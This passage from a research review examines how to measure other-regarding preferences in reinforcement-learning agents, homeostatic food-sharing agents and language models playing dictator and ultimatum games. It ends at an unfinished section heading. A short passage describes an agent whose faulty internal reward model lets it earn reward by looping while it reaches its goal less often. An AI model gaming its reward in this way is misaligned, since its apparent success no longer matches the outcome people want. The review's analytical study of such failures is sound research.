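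The removal test also works only if the agent is still learning. The agents without an internal reward model stopped helping because training continued after the caregiver left, when helping had a cost and no benefit. If the researchers had fixed the agents' parameters when the caregiver left, those agents would probably have kept moving boulders, whatever their original motivation. The tall agents' parameters were fixed during testing, so their helping could not fade. To run a removal test on them, Mao and colleagues would have to restart training with β set to zero and measure how long the helping lasted. It would presumably disappear, since the tall agents have nothing like an internal reward model to replace the penalty.

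An internal reward can also rise when the outcome it is supposed to track does not improve. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the data in the single-agent task, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty model rewarded. A helping agent with a similarly faulty model could earn high internal reward while the other player stayed behind the boulder. Similarly, the tall agent can avoid its penalty by eating less while the short agent goes hungry.

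## Food sharing between agents that regulate their own energy

In the fruit environment, the tall agent got as much reward for eating its hundredth fruit as for its first. Animals usually stop eating when they have had enough, because their bodies regulate themselves through homeostasis, which keeps energy, temperature and other internal conditions within a range that supports life. A homeostatic agent is a program with a simple version of this process. Its energy level falls over time, and it acts to keep the level near a set point.

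Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, found that agents that regulate their own energy gave food away only under homeostatic coupling, in which a partner's energy shortfall becomes part of the agent's own internal shortfall signal. Agents that could see their partner's energy but had no such coupling kept the food.

### Reward for getting closer to the set point

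The agent's drive, D, measures how far its energy is from the set point. Its reward at each step is the amount by which its drive has fallen:

$$r_{t+1} = k\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Here k is a positive constant that scales the reward. The agent is therefore rewarded for eating when it is short of energy, but not when its drive is already at its minimum. In two of Yoshida and Man's three environments, drive is the square of the distance from the set point, so overeating raises drive and lowers the agent's reward.

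### Monkeys on either side of a mesh

Yoshida and Man wanted the simplest situation in which sharing could occur and found it in experiments with capuchin monkeys. In *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys* (de Waal, 2000), two monkeys sat on opposite sides of a mesh. One had apple pieces for 20 minutes, then the other had carrot pieces for 20 minutes. A monkey with food can keep all of it by staying away from the mesh, but capuchins often come close and drop pieces where their neighbour can reach them. De Waal and Berger (2000) call this "facilitated taking".

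It is unclear whether the monkeys do this because their neighbour is hungry. In an earlier experiment, Hattori and colleagues found that capuchins shared less after watching their partner eat. Schino, Francesconi and Addessi (2025), in *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, partly repeated that experiment over 278 sessions. The partner first got carrot, banana or nothing, either in view of the other monkey or behind an opaque panel. The other monkey then got 150 grams of apple. How much it shared did not depend on what it had seen its partner eat. Yoshida and Man's model therefore demonstrates a mechanism that could produce sharing, but capuchins may share for a different reason.

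Sharing in the model is also more deliberate than it usually is in capuchins. The model's actor has to choose between eating and passing, whereas most transfers through the mesh happen because a monkey lets food fall. In the simplest environment, the partner cannot act. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* says that a food-sharing experiment must at least let the recipient signal its interest. Leaving out this signal makes the model less like the monkeys' situation, but rules out begging as an explanation for sharing.

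### Observation against coupling

In the simplest environment, each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the actor either eats the food, which sets its own energy to high, or passes it, which sets its partner's energy to high. The actor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low.

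Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of actor. They call observing the partner's energy "cognitive empathy" and being coupled to it "affective empathy".

| Condition | Does the actor observe its partner's energy? | Does its partner's drive enter its own? | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Observation only | Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
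| Coupling only | No | Yes | It passed food often, without regard to its partner's current energy |
| Both | Yes | Yes | It passed food more selectively, when its partner's energy was low |

For the coupled actors, total drive is

$$D = D_{actor} + 0.5\,D_{partner}$$

Suppose the actor's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing the food lowers the partner's drive by 2.94, which lowers the actor's total drive by 1.47. Passing also exposes the actor to a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, an expected rise of 0.29, so the actor still gains by passing. If both agents have low energy, eating lowers the actor's total drive by 2.94 and passing lowers it by only 1.47, so the actor should eat first and feed its partner on the next step.

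Since reward is the fall in total drive, a coupled actor's reward is its own relief plus half of its partner's. This is the weighted model with w = 0.5, applied to relief from hunger instead of food. Yoshida and Man in effect rewarded these actors for feeding their partners, so the coupling result is less surprising than it may sound. It is also unsurprising that observation alone failed, because knowing that a partner is hungry helps a selfish agent only if the partner's hunger affects the agent in some way.

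The coupling-only actor shows how a behavioural control could mislead. After training, its network receives only the actor's own energy as input. Removing the partner would not affect that input, so the actor would keep passing food. A non-social control would therefore classify its sharing as a habit. That would be right in a sense, but the actor acquired the habit only because passing had relieved its partner during training.

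### A grid, an open field and a learned signal

The other two environments require the actor to travel. In the grid, five positions in a row separate the food on the right from a trapped partner on the left. The actor has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 per meal. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

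In the open field, the agents have no fixed roles. Both can move, eat and pass food to each other, but an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on the other to feed it. While both can move, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that cuts its energy to −0.7 and immobilises it. Yoshida and Man illustrate one sequence in which a coupled agent collects food and brings it to its immobilised partner, which can then move again.

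Agents in the two uncoupled conditions never learned to share in 20 training runs in each environment. Yoshida and Man report sharing rates only as graphs, but they give survival times for a version of the grid in which the actor has to infer its partner's energy. A fixed formula turns each agent's energy into five numbers that the other can see, a crude equivalent of a facial expression. The actor learns to decode its own energy from its own expression, then applies the same decoder to its partner's expression. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average. Where there are two figures, one is for actors that observed the raw expression and the other is for actors that observed the decoded energy.

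| Condition | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

The observation-only actors probably let their partners starve, since a partner that started at the set point and never ate would reach −1 after about 333 steps. The intervals around 2,147 and 2,812 overlap, so it is unclear whether observation adds anything to coupling. Training the decoder clearly helped only when the actor had both observation and coupling.

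Coupled actors with an untrained decoder still kept their partners alive for well over 1,000 steps. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and did not find it in the simplest environment. They suspect it is related to energy being continuous in the grid. An untrained decoder produces the wrong energy level, but its output still changes when the partner's energy does, so the actor may have received a distorted signal of that energy.

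### Whether the partner's survival serves the actor

All three environments have a rule that could give the actor a selfish reason to share. In the simplest one, the episode ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row. If the actor earned reward for as long as the episode lasted, it would have the same kind of reason to feed its partner that a selfish parent has in Daycare.

Yoshida and Man's own analysis covers only part of this problem. They list every transition between the agents' energy states and point out that passing always leaves the actor at risk of low energy, while eating does not. They conclude that eating is always best for an actor that regulates only its own energy. They make the same argument in an earlier workshop paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024). They do not mention in either version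 of the argument that the episode can end.

Their reward formula fills the gap. Because each reward is a difference between two successive drives, the rewards over an episode add up to

$$k\,(D_{start} - D_{end})$$

before discounting, so a longer episode earns nothing in itself. An uncoupled actor that always eats brings its drive to the minimum on the first step and keeps it there. Every later reward is zero, and the actor loses nothing when its partner starves and the episode ends. Discounting does not change this, because no other strategy can lower its drive sooner or further. If the designers had paid the actor one point for each step it survived, the rule would have given it a strong reason to share.

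The same rule applied in all four conditions, but the uncoupled actors did not learn to share, so the rule was not enough to produce sharing.

In the open field, an actor may later need its partner's help, but this gives it little selfish reason to help now. An agent has an accident only once in 2,000 steps on average, and the agents discount future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away has almost no value. Accidents also happen only while both agents can move, so a selfish actor is slightly safer if it leaves its partner immobilised.

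The rule may still have made sharing easier for the coupled actors to learn, because it gave them a deadline for feeding their partners. Training the same agents without the rule would show whether it did.

### A hand-built agent without the hidden incentive

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed the rule, so a partner's death does not end the actor's episode, though the agent is very different. Sanyal, the sole author, is an independent research engineer. The tentative schedule for ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, lists the study as a full paper (*ALIFE2026 Program*, 2026).

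Sanyal's actor does not learn. Sanyal wrote its equations by hand, and it chooses an action by simulating what would follow from each option and scoring the internal states it predicts for itself. Its distress is the shortfall of its estimated energy from a set point, s, and it estimates its partner's distress in the same way. The coupling adds the two:

$$d_{self} = \max(0,\; s - E_{self})$$

$$d_{other} = \max(0,\; s - E_{other})$$

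$$d_{coupled} = d_{self} + \lambda\, d_{other}$$

Suppose the set point is 0.7, the actor's energy is 0.55 and its partner's is 0.20. The actor's own distress is 0.15 and its partner's is 0.50. The coupled distress is 0.15 when λ = 0 and 0.625 when λ = 0.95.

The planner then scores each option using four internal quantities. The score rises with valence, a proxy for how good the actor's state is, and falls with arousal, lingering salience and "body-budget error". Coupled distress affects these quantities, but Sanyal adds no separate term for the partner's welfare.

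In the one-step task, the actor has one piece of food and can eat it, pass it or do nothing. The actor's energy starts at 0.55 and its partner's at 0.20. An exact calculation shows that the best choice switches from eating to passing at λ ≈ 0.91. Sanyal ran the coupled actors with λ = 0.95, just above that threshold.

At λ = 0.95, passing has a better overall score than eating, by 0.077. It is still slightly worse for valence and body-budget error, but it lowers arousal by enough to outweigh both. Without coupling, passing is worse than eating by 0.400. Most of the difference between those two figures comes from valence, which passing reduces much less when the actor is coupled.

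The corridor task requires a sequence of actions. The actor starts in the middle, with food at the left end, its partner at the right end and a hazard between them. An uncoupled actor fetches the food and eats it. A coupled actor carries it past the hazard and hands it over at step 9 of 18. The planner looks ten steps ahead, so the delivery is only just within its range from the starting position.

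| Task | Coupled? | Actor's final energy | Partner's final energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| One step | Yes | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Corridor | No | 0.745 | 0.02 |
| Corridor | Yes | 0.605 | 0.27 |

In both tasks, the coupled actor ends with less energy than if it had eaten, so its choice is altruistic in its effects. Sanyal counts a "rescue" whenever the partner's energy rises above its starting value, even if the partner does not reach the set point.

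Actors that had access to their partner's energy without coupling behaved exactly like those that had no access. The design guaranteed this result, because with λ = 0 the partner's energy does not affect the score. Sanyal acknowledges this and does not claim that observation could never lead to helping in a richer system. Yoshida and Man's version is a slightly stronger test, because their observation-only network could have learned to use the information about its partner if that had been advantageous.

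The tasks are also deterministic. Sanyal ran each condition under 64 random seeds and got the same trajectory every time, so a help rate of 100% reflects one sequence of actions, not 64 independent successes. The results are best read as facts about how this controller works, and are weak evidence of how often coupled agents in general would help.

### Coupled but not helping

Sanyal then varied λ from 0 to 1 in the corridor at three levels of metabolic load. Under low load, the actor helped at every tested value from 0.25 upwards. This is far below the threshold of 0.91 in the one-step task, so there is no single amount of coupling at which an agent becomes helpful. More coupling was not always better for the pair, and at λ = 1 the actor used much more of its own energy to help.

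Under medium and high load, the actor did not help at any value of λ. Its partner's distress still counted toward its own, with a weight as high as 1, but the planner found no plan in which helping was better than not helping. Sanyal attributes this to conditions such as energy demand and the time available. The load settings changed both the energy gained from food and the energy used by living and moving, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these changes stopped the helping.

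Someone who watched only the behaviour under high load could not tell a strongly coupled actor from an indifferent one. Similarly, if one of Mao and colleagues' agents stops helping as the desert widens, it may have lost its reason to help, or it may still have a reason that is no longer strong enough.

### Cutting the connection

In a lesion study, researchers damage one part of a system to find out what that part does. Sanyal applied three lesions to the coupled actors and left the planner, the available actions and the task unchanged.

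- The sham lesion is the control for the procedure itself and leaves the coupling working. The actors went on helping in both tasks.
- The second lesion switches the coupling off. Helping stopped in both tasks, and in the corridor the partner's final energy fell from 0.27 to 0.02.
- The third shuffles the partner signal, so that the actor is coupled to an incorrect value for its partner's energy. Helping stopped in both tasks here too.

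Setting λ to zero switches the coupling off. In the one-step task, the actor then scores exactly the same as one that never had any coupling, which confirms that nothing else in the program was causing it to help.

The shuffled signal is more informative because it tests whether an actor helps whenever an additional number raises its distress, whatever that number represents. The result suggests that the signal has to be accurate. But if a wrong signal makes a starving partner appear well fed, the actor has no distress to relieve and will stop helping. It would be useful to also test the opposite error, where the signal makes a well-fed partner appear to be starving. A coupled actor should then give its food to a partner that doesn't need it.

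### Relieving one's own distress

A coupled actor feeds its partner because doing so improves its own internal state. One could say that it is self-interested, with an unusual input. On this view, the partner matters to the actor only as a source of discomfort, much as a crying baby does to a train passenger who wants to sleep. Sanyal calls the planner "self-directed" and claims neither empathy nor altruism for it.

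The opposing view is that every agent acts on its own internal states, including a person who helps out of compassion. If that made an action selfish, every action would be selfish, and the word would no longer distinguish an agent that eats its food from one that passes it to its partner. As with Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal reward, whether the preference is other-regarding depends on what the internal state responds to. The coupled actor's distress rises because its partner is short of energy, and relieving that distress leaves the actor with less energy. If we measure the actor's own payoff before adding any social term, as we did for the tall agent, its preference is other-regarding.

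Sanyal makes a further claim, that coupling is not just a social reward bonus under another name. He gives two reasons. The partner's state changes the actor's distress before the planner scores anything, and cutting the connection abolishes helping while leaving the rest of the planner intact. Neither reason is decisive. Removing a welfare bonus from the score would also abolish helping and leave everything else intact. And in Sanyal's implementation, body-budget error simply is coupled distress, with a weight of −0.4 in the score. At λ = 0.95, that part of the score comes to

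$$-0.4\,d_{self} - 0.38\,d_{other}$$

which is a weighted sum of the two agents' shortfalls, just like the weighted model.

Coupling and a welfare bonus should lead to different choices if the actor can block its partner's signal and its planner can foresee the effect. Blocking would remove the distress that comes from the partner without giving up any food, so a coupled actor should block the signal and eat. An actor whose score included its partner's actual energy would gain nothing by blocking and should still pass the food. Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal gave their actors this option. In their tasks the only way to stop the distress was to feed the partner, so the preference they built is other-regarding only as long as the signal is accurate and the actor can't escape it.

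Lesions show which internal connection the helping depends on, although they cannot settle this dispute, since both sides agree that the distress signal causes the helping. Behavioural tests cannot identify that connection. Emptying the enclosure next to a chimpanzee, for example, removes its company as well as a recipient for the food, whereas switching off the coupling removes one number and leaves the partner in place. A lesion can also distinguish two actors that behave identically, such as one that passes food because of the coupling and one that gets a bonus for every pass.

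Lesioning the connection works as a test only if researchers know where it is and the agent still uses it when it decides. Sanyal's actor computes its coupled distress at every step, so the lesion takes effect at once. In Yoshida and Man's agents, the coupling is part of the reward, which shapes the network only during training. As with the caregiver's reward in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, switching it off afterwards would change nothing unless the agents kept learning. If an agent had the coupling and could also observe its partner's energy, researchers could instead scramble that observation. This would show whether the agent's food passing depends on its partner's current state, but not why it learned to respond to that state.

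## Language models dividing money and tokens

Researchers mostly use games from economics to test how a language model treats others, because the model has no energy level to regulate and no explicitly programmed weight on another player's payoff. They describe a sum of money, let the model divide it, and infer a motive from the division. The recipient has to accept the division in the dictator game but can refuse it in the ultimatum game, leaving both players with nothing.

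### An offer of tokens

Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to give models something real to divide. OpenAI charged by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so they offered to buy tokens for each model's own services. They tested four OpenAI models in December 2022, of which text-davinci-003 was by far the most capable.

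In the first experiment, nobody else could gain or lose. In the accept version, the model got nothing if it wrote "0" and could take up to X tokens by writing a higher number, so the best answer was X. In the refuse version, it got X tokens if it wrote "0" and could turn some down by writing a higher number, so the best answer was 0. A model that copied the largest number in the prompt would get everything in the accept version and nothing in the refuse version. X was every whole number from 10 to 1,000, which made 7,928 decisions across the two versions and four models.

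The second experiment was a dictator game with 19,820 decisions. A model could keep all X tokens by writing "0", or share some with one of the other three models, with Johnson, or with a charity of his choice.

| Model | Unreadable answers when alone | Took the most it could, accept version | Took the most it could, refuse version | Median share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
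| text-ada-001 | 63% | 0.4% | 64% | 0.3% |
| text-babbage-001 | 1% | 37% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| text-curie-001 | 11% | 2% | 31% | 1.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.1% | 87% | 98% | 29.8% |

The tiny gifts in the last column are no evidence that the three weaker models were selfish, since these models could not reliably secure tokens for themselves when alone. text-ada-001 gave exactly one token in 95% of its choices, whatever the stakes, but its prompt asked for a number "between 1 and" the total, so it may have copied the 1. In the first experiment, text-babbage-001 took the maximum far more often in the accept version than in the refuse version, which would happen if it sometimes copied the largest number.

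Generosity can mislead in the same way. A model that wrote random numbers between 0 and X would give away half on average and look fair. A gift is evidence of a preference only if the model would otherwise have kept the tokens, which the self-interest baseline tests. This baseline combines the comprehension test and the non-social control from the animal experiments.

Only text-davinci-003 passed. Writing "0" kept everything in both the refuse version and the dictator game. The model wrote "0" 98% of the time in the refuse version, but gave away less than 1% in only 6% of its dictator game decisions. The two versions differed in wording as well as recipient, and an invitation to "share" tokens sounds more attractive than an invitation to "refuse" them. A closer control would let the model share tokens with an account that nobody could use.

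It is doubtful that the tokens were a reward to the model. Buying more of them means that the model processes more text, which could equally be described as extra work. Its parameters stay the same, it does not remember the purchase the next time someone uses it, and the money goes to OpenAI. In the baseline, the answers of text-davinci-003 tracked the number that the prompt presented as its gain, which gives "own payoff" a usable meaning within the experiment but does not show that the model gave anything up. The same problem affects every experiment in which a model appears to make a sacrifice, because it is unclear whether a model has anything to lose.

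The effect of the recipient's identity is also unclear. The median gift from text-davinci-003 was 32% to 36% of the tokens when the recipient was another model, 22% when it was Johnson and 24% when it was the charity. Johnson and Obradovich compare this to favouring one's own group or kin. However, Johnson was also the buyer, so a gift to him just reduced what he spent. In the prompts, another model would also "use" its tokens, while Johnson would keep their value in cash. A test for favouritism would have to keep the use of the tokens the same and change only who benefits.

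### Half of the money, in ten wordings

Three years later, models followed instructions much better, but researchers had learned to distrust results from a single prompt. *Benevolent Dictators?* tested eight models from eight companies, using ten neutral versions of the same request to divide $10. It ran each version ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition. It then changed one thing at a time: the amount, the unit (including litres of water and kilograms of rice) or the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message.

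Most models usually split the sum equally, whereas people in dictator games give away about 28% on average. When the models departed from an equal split, they tended to give away more than half, although Qwen was more often selfish. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to 50% in every condition.

Other models were much less steady. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" than when it used "Bitcoin", although both names refer to the same currency. A long system prompt that DeepSeek uses in its own product made several companies' models more generous, while short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference. In a related experiment, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the emotional context and the stakes, which ranged from $5 to $15. Models that reason before answering gave more after a prompt designed to evoke sadness than after a neutral one, although the sadness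 didn't affect anyone's payoff.

*Benevolent Dictators?* does not include a self-interest baseline. The paper mentions an absence of self-interest as one possible explanation for the equal splits, along with training and a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer. A task like Johnson and Obradovich's first experiment, which tests how much a model takes when alone, would help to separate these explanations. A model that gives away half but takes everything when alone is at least treating the two situations differently, whereas a model that also leaves half when alone has no evident interest in money, so sharing it may not be a sacrifice.

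### How one change of wording alters an estimate

An estimate of a model's concern for others can depend on how the experimenter words the task, even when the possible outcomes are identical. In an invented example, a model gives the other player 50 tokens when asked, "You have 100 tokens; how many do you give to the other player?", but 20 when told, "Allocate 100 tokens between your account and the other player's account".

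The linear models from the start of the report cannot produce both answers. If g is the gift, the weighted model gives

$$u = (100 - g) + wg = 100 + (w - 1)g$$

so the actor should give nothing if w is below 1 and everything if w is above 1. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula it should give nothing if β is below 0.5 and half if β is above 0.5. Experimenters who want to explain a gift of 20 must add random error or assume that each extra token is worth less than the one before. A simple version of the second approach uses logarithms:

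$$u = \ln(100 - g) + w\ln(g)$$

This is highest when g/(100 − g) = w. The first wording therefore gives w = 50/50 = 1, suggesting that the model values the recipient's payoff as much as its own, and the second gives w = 20/80 = 0.25, suggesting that it values the recipient's payoff a quarter as much.

The two estimates lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the model has 60 tokens and the recipient has 40, and the model can give up 10 so that the recipient gains 20. Giving them up changes u by ln(50/60) + w ln(60/40), or −0.18 + 0.41w, which is positive if w is above about 0.45. The first estimate predicts that the model will help, and the second predicts that it won't. Averaging the two gifts gives 35 tokens and a w of 0.54, which predicts helping but doesn't match the model's behaviour under either wording.

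More repetitions would not solve the problem. If the model gave between 49 and 51 in a thousand runs of the first wording, the estimate would be precise only for that wording. The experimenter should report the spread across wordings as well as the error within each.

Changing the outcomes is as important as changing the words. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tells the model that the recipient starts with nothing. If the recipient instead started with 60 tokens, an actor with w = 1 should give only 20, which leaves both players with 80. An actor with a strong dislike of inequality should do the same. A model that has learned to split the tokens it is given evenly will still give 50. This variation separates concern for the outcome from a rule about dividing, which the standard game cannot do.

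*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) points out another limitation of the standard game, which is that it does not distinguish concern for others from a preference for equality, because the total is fixed. The task that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues gave to people has the same ambiguity.

### When the recipient can refuse

In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer may offer a good share to avoid a refusal, so offers are weaker evidence of concern for the other player. The responder's choice is easier to interpret, because refusing a positive offer always means giving up money. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in both roles with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human, and the other player was either a human or an AI. They aimed for at least 50 runs of each combination, started a new conversation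 for each run, and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers.

The lowest share that a responder will accept gives an estimate of α, its dislike of being behind. If the offer is a fraction s of the money, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and refusing is worth 0. The responder is indifferent at the lowest share it will accept, so α = s/(1 − 2s) at that share. The last column shows α calculated from each model's average threshold.

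| Model | Average offer | Lowest share accepted, on average | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 16% | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% | 7.1 |

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical human range for α, so four of the six models show much less aversion to unfavourable offers than people do. The figure for Mistral is very imprecise, since a threshold of 45% would imply an α of 4.5 and one of 48% an α of 12. The paper also estimates β, the dislike of being ahead, from the average offer, so a proposer that offers more only to avoid a refusal would appear to dislike being ahead.

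People usually offer 40% to 50%. Two of the models offered well over half, which is hard to explain by either fear of refusal or dislike of inequality. A proposer that only fears refusal can expect anyone who dislikes being behind to accept half, and one that dislikes inequality has no reason to offer more, since that would leave it behind. Some of these offers look like mistakes. In one answer, Mistral advised a human to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to maximise the chance of getting something. Araujo and Uhlig call such offers altruistic, but they also found that in many models' explanations, refusal is the main danger.

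In a regression that controls for stakes and player types, the larger Llama model offered about 92% of a $10 sum when it played for itself against an AI, but about 20% when it advised a human. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama also offered less as advisers, though Gemma and Mistral did not reliably do so. One possible explanation is that a helpful assistant looks after its user's money but has no money of its own to look after. If so, the offers a model makes when playing for itself are a poor guide to what it would do with something it was trained to protect.

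Most of the models also became less generous as the sum rose from $10 to $10,000. No model would receive the money, so a larger sum did not mean a larger sacrifice, but it can still affect the choices of a model that has learned how people write about large sums.

A responder's acceptance of an offer can also be misread as altruism. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) measures altruism by whether a Llama model accepts an offer of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. Accepting makes both players better off than refusing, so selfish and altruistic responders should both accept every offer. The task can show how willing the model is to refuse an unequal division, but it fails a reward audit as a test of altruism.

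### Fitting a utility function

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fit a utility function to each model rather than only reporting average gifts. They tested ten models that anyone can download, including several from Mistral and Microsoft. In their dictator game, the other player could reject the offer, but the dictator then kept the whole sum and so lost nothing from a rejection.

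Most of the models offered close to half. Gemma 3 always gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually gave little. The size of the sum made no meaningful difference, but the model's role sometimes did. When Cook and colleagues asked Mistral Small 3.2 to advise the dictator, it recommended giving about 6%. When they described the same game in the third person and asked it to be the dictator, it gave about 51%. Llama 4 Scout went from about 1% to 45% with the same change.

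Some models seem to have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified offering 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers in that range. Gemma 3 defended offering nothing by betting that the other player would accept "something rather than nothing". Both arguments fit the ultimatum game, but in this game the dictator would have lost nothing if the other player had rejected the offer. Some of the apparent generosity may therefore be a strategy carried over from the ultimatum game.

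Cook and colleagues tried to check the models' understanding with a "pie game", in which one player divides the sum into two shares and the other chooses first. All the models divided it close to equally, which is the best selfish strategy. But a model that split every sum in half would do the same, so the pie game cannot replace a self-interest baseline.

Their utility function for an offer p, as a share of the total, is Fehr and Schmidt's with two players. Cook and colleagues swap the two Greek letters, but here β is again the dislike of being ahead:

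$$v(p) = (1 - p) - \beta\max(1 - 2p,\,0) - \alpha\max(2p - 1,\,0)$$

They assume that the model picks each offer with probability proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where a larger λ means more random choices. They then find the values of α, β and λ that make the observed offers most likely. Converted from logarithms, their estimates of β include 3.7 for OLMo 2, 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2, 1.5 for Phi 4 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. For people, they cite values of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two kinds of aversion. They conclude that most of the models show notably more aversion to inequality than people do.

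The offers support only part of that conclusion. Raising the offer changes v at a rate of 2β − 1 below half and −(1 + 2α) above half. The predicted offers depend only on these two rates divided by λ, so the data supply two quantities for estimating three unknowns. For OLMo 2, the reported β of 3.7 and α of 1.1 predict the same offers as a β of 2.0 and an α of 0.25, provided that λ is a little under half as large. Offers that cluster near half indicate that β is above 0.5, which is higher than either human figure, but not how far above 0.5 it is.

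Better experiments would vary how much the recipient gains from each token given up, so that one token might be worth two or three to the recipient. Experimenters should also check that a utility function makes sense for a model before fitting one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does this for gambles, testing whether each model's choices meet basic consistency conditions before estimating its risk aversion. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* allows the weight on inequality to be negative, so a model can turn out to prefer unequal outcomes.

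### Changing the story and changing the model

Cook and colleagues then tried to shift these preferences in three ways. First, they gave each model 60 personas, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas, and collected about 25,000 answers per model. The choice of persona explained roughly two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than about 6% for any other model. Most of the others kept dividing the money fairly evenly and justified the split in the persona's voice.

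The second was to disguise the game. In one version, a currency trader offers to sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer refuses, the trader gets the full market price. As in the dictator game, the trader makes the most money with p = 0. The models' offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models chose exactly zero.

This could mean that the models had been recalling published experiments. Cook and colleagues found references to the academic literature in the models' reasoning, and they think the disguise worked partly by steering the models away from it. But the disguise also replaced a fellow player with a financial institution. A person might happily give a stranger $50 but see no reason to give a bank a discount. The two versions are equivalent for an actor that cares only about its own money, but not for one that cares who receives the rest. A fair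 test of recall would change the story but keep the same recipient.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a more systematic way to detect recall. It runs each game in four versions: the standard one, one with a new story and the same payoffs, one with a new story and new numbers, and one whose payoffs make the well-known human result unprofitable. In the last version of the ultimatum game, a responder gets 40 points for refusing, so a selfish responder should refuse an offer of 37 and accept 45. A model that relies on what it has read about human responders would probably accept both. Slight concern for the proposer could also lead a model to accept 37, so the test is better at distinguishing memory from calculation than at distinguishing either from altruism.

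Araujo and Uhlig think that copying from the literature played little part in their results. They base this on the models' explanations, which they warn are unreliable. The range of offers in their table is better evidence, since a model repeating the usual human result would offer 40% to 50%. But the literature also contains the theoretical prediction that a rational proposer will offer almost nothing, and GPT-5 mini's explanations repeat that argument, so both near-equal and near-zero offers can come from memory.

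The third method acts inside the model. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" in one and "a fair and equitable agent" in the other. They recorded the model's internal activity for both and subtracted one record from the other. The result, called a control vector, is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the difference in wording. They then added a multiple of this vector at each step as the model answered a new prompt:

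new activity = usual activity + s × control vector

Cook and colleagues built the vector from the currency story, but it still changed offers in the dictator game. Positive values of s moved offers towards zero, and negative values moved them towards half. At extreme values of s, even Gemma 3 began to make equal offers.

Like Sanyal's lesions, a control vector changes the agent's internal state without changing the task. But Sanyal cut a signal that carried the partner's energy level, while the control vector represents a contrast between words about fairness and words about self-interest. Its effect on the model's offers shows that they depend on something associated with those words, but the model could respond this way without tracking what the recipient gets.

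### Fairness that came from training

Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of fairness. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that this training makes some models too generous. Cook and colleagues add that models may give the answer that seems most socially acceptable, as people do in surveys. On this view, an equal split reflects what the developer rewarded and isn't evidence about the model's preferences.

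A preference that someone taught can still be a preference, so that conclusion does not follow from where the behaviour came from. Mao and colleagues put a dislike of being ahead directly into the reward of their tall agents, and parents encourage toddlers to help. Training may have taught a model to make its choices depend on what others get, or it may have taught the model that "half each" is a good answer to questions about dividing money. Only the first is an other-regarding preference, and the case of the recipient who already has 60 tokens would help to show which one the model learned.

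*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, summarises an experiment in which GPT-4o played ultimatum games, trust games and Prisoner's Dilemmas in 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, with six sets of payoffs for each game. Its estimated dislike of being ahead (β) was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, while its dislike of being behind was close to the human level. But its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Chen and colleagues call such assistants "nice but naïve". A model that ignores payoffs can still receive a high β, because fitting the formula to its generous choices can register them as a dislike of being ahead.

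The same team then trained copies of GPT-4o on a few hundred examples generated from a chosen utility function. Some examples showed the choices of a purely selfish agent, and others showed those of an agent that also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. When the researchers re-estimated the copies' preferences, the estimates had moved towards the functions used in training, and the copies' choices fitted their beliefs about the other player better than before. As positive controls, these copies show that the games can reveal a difference in preferences when there is one, and that language models can learn to respond to payoffs.

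### Paying to punish

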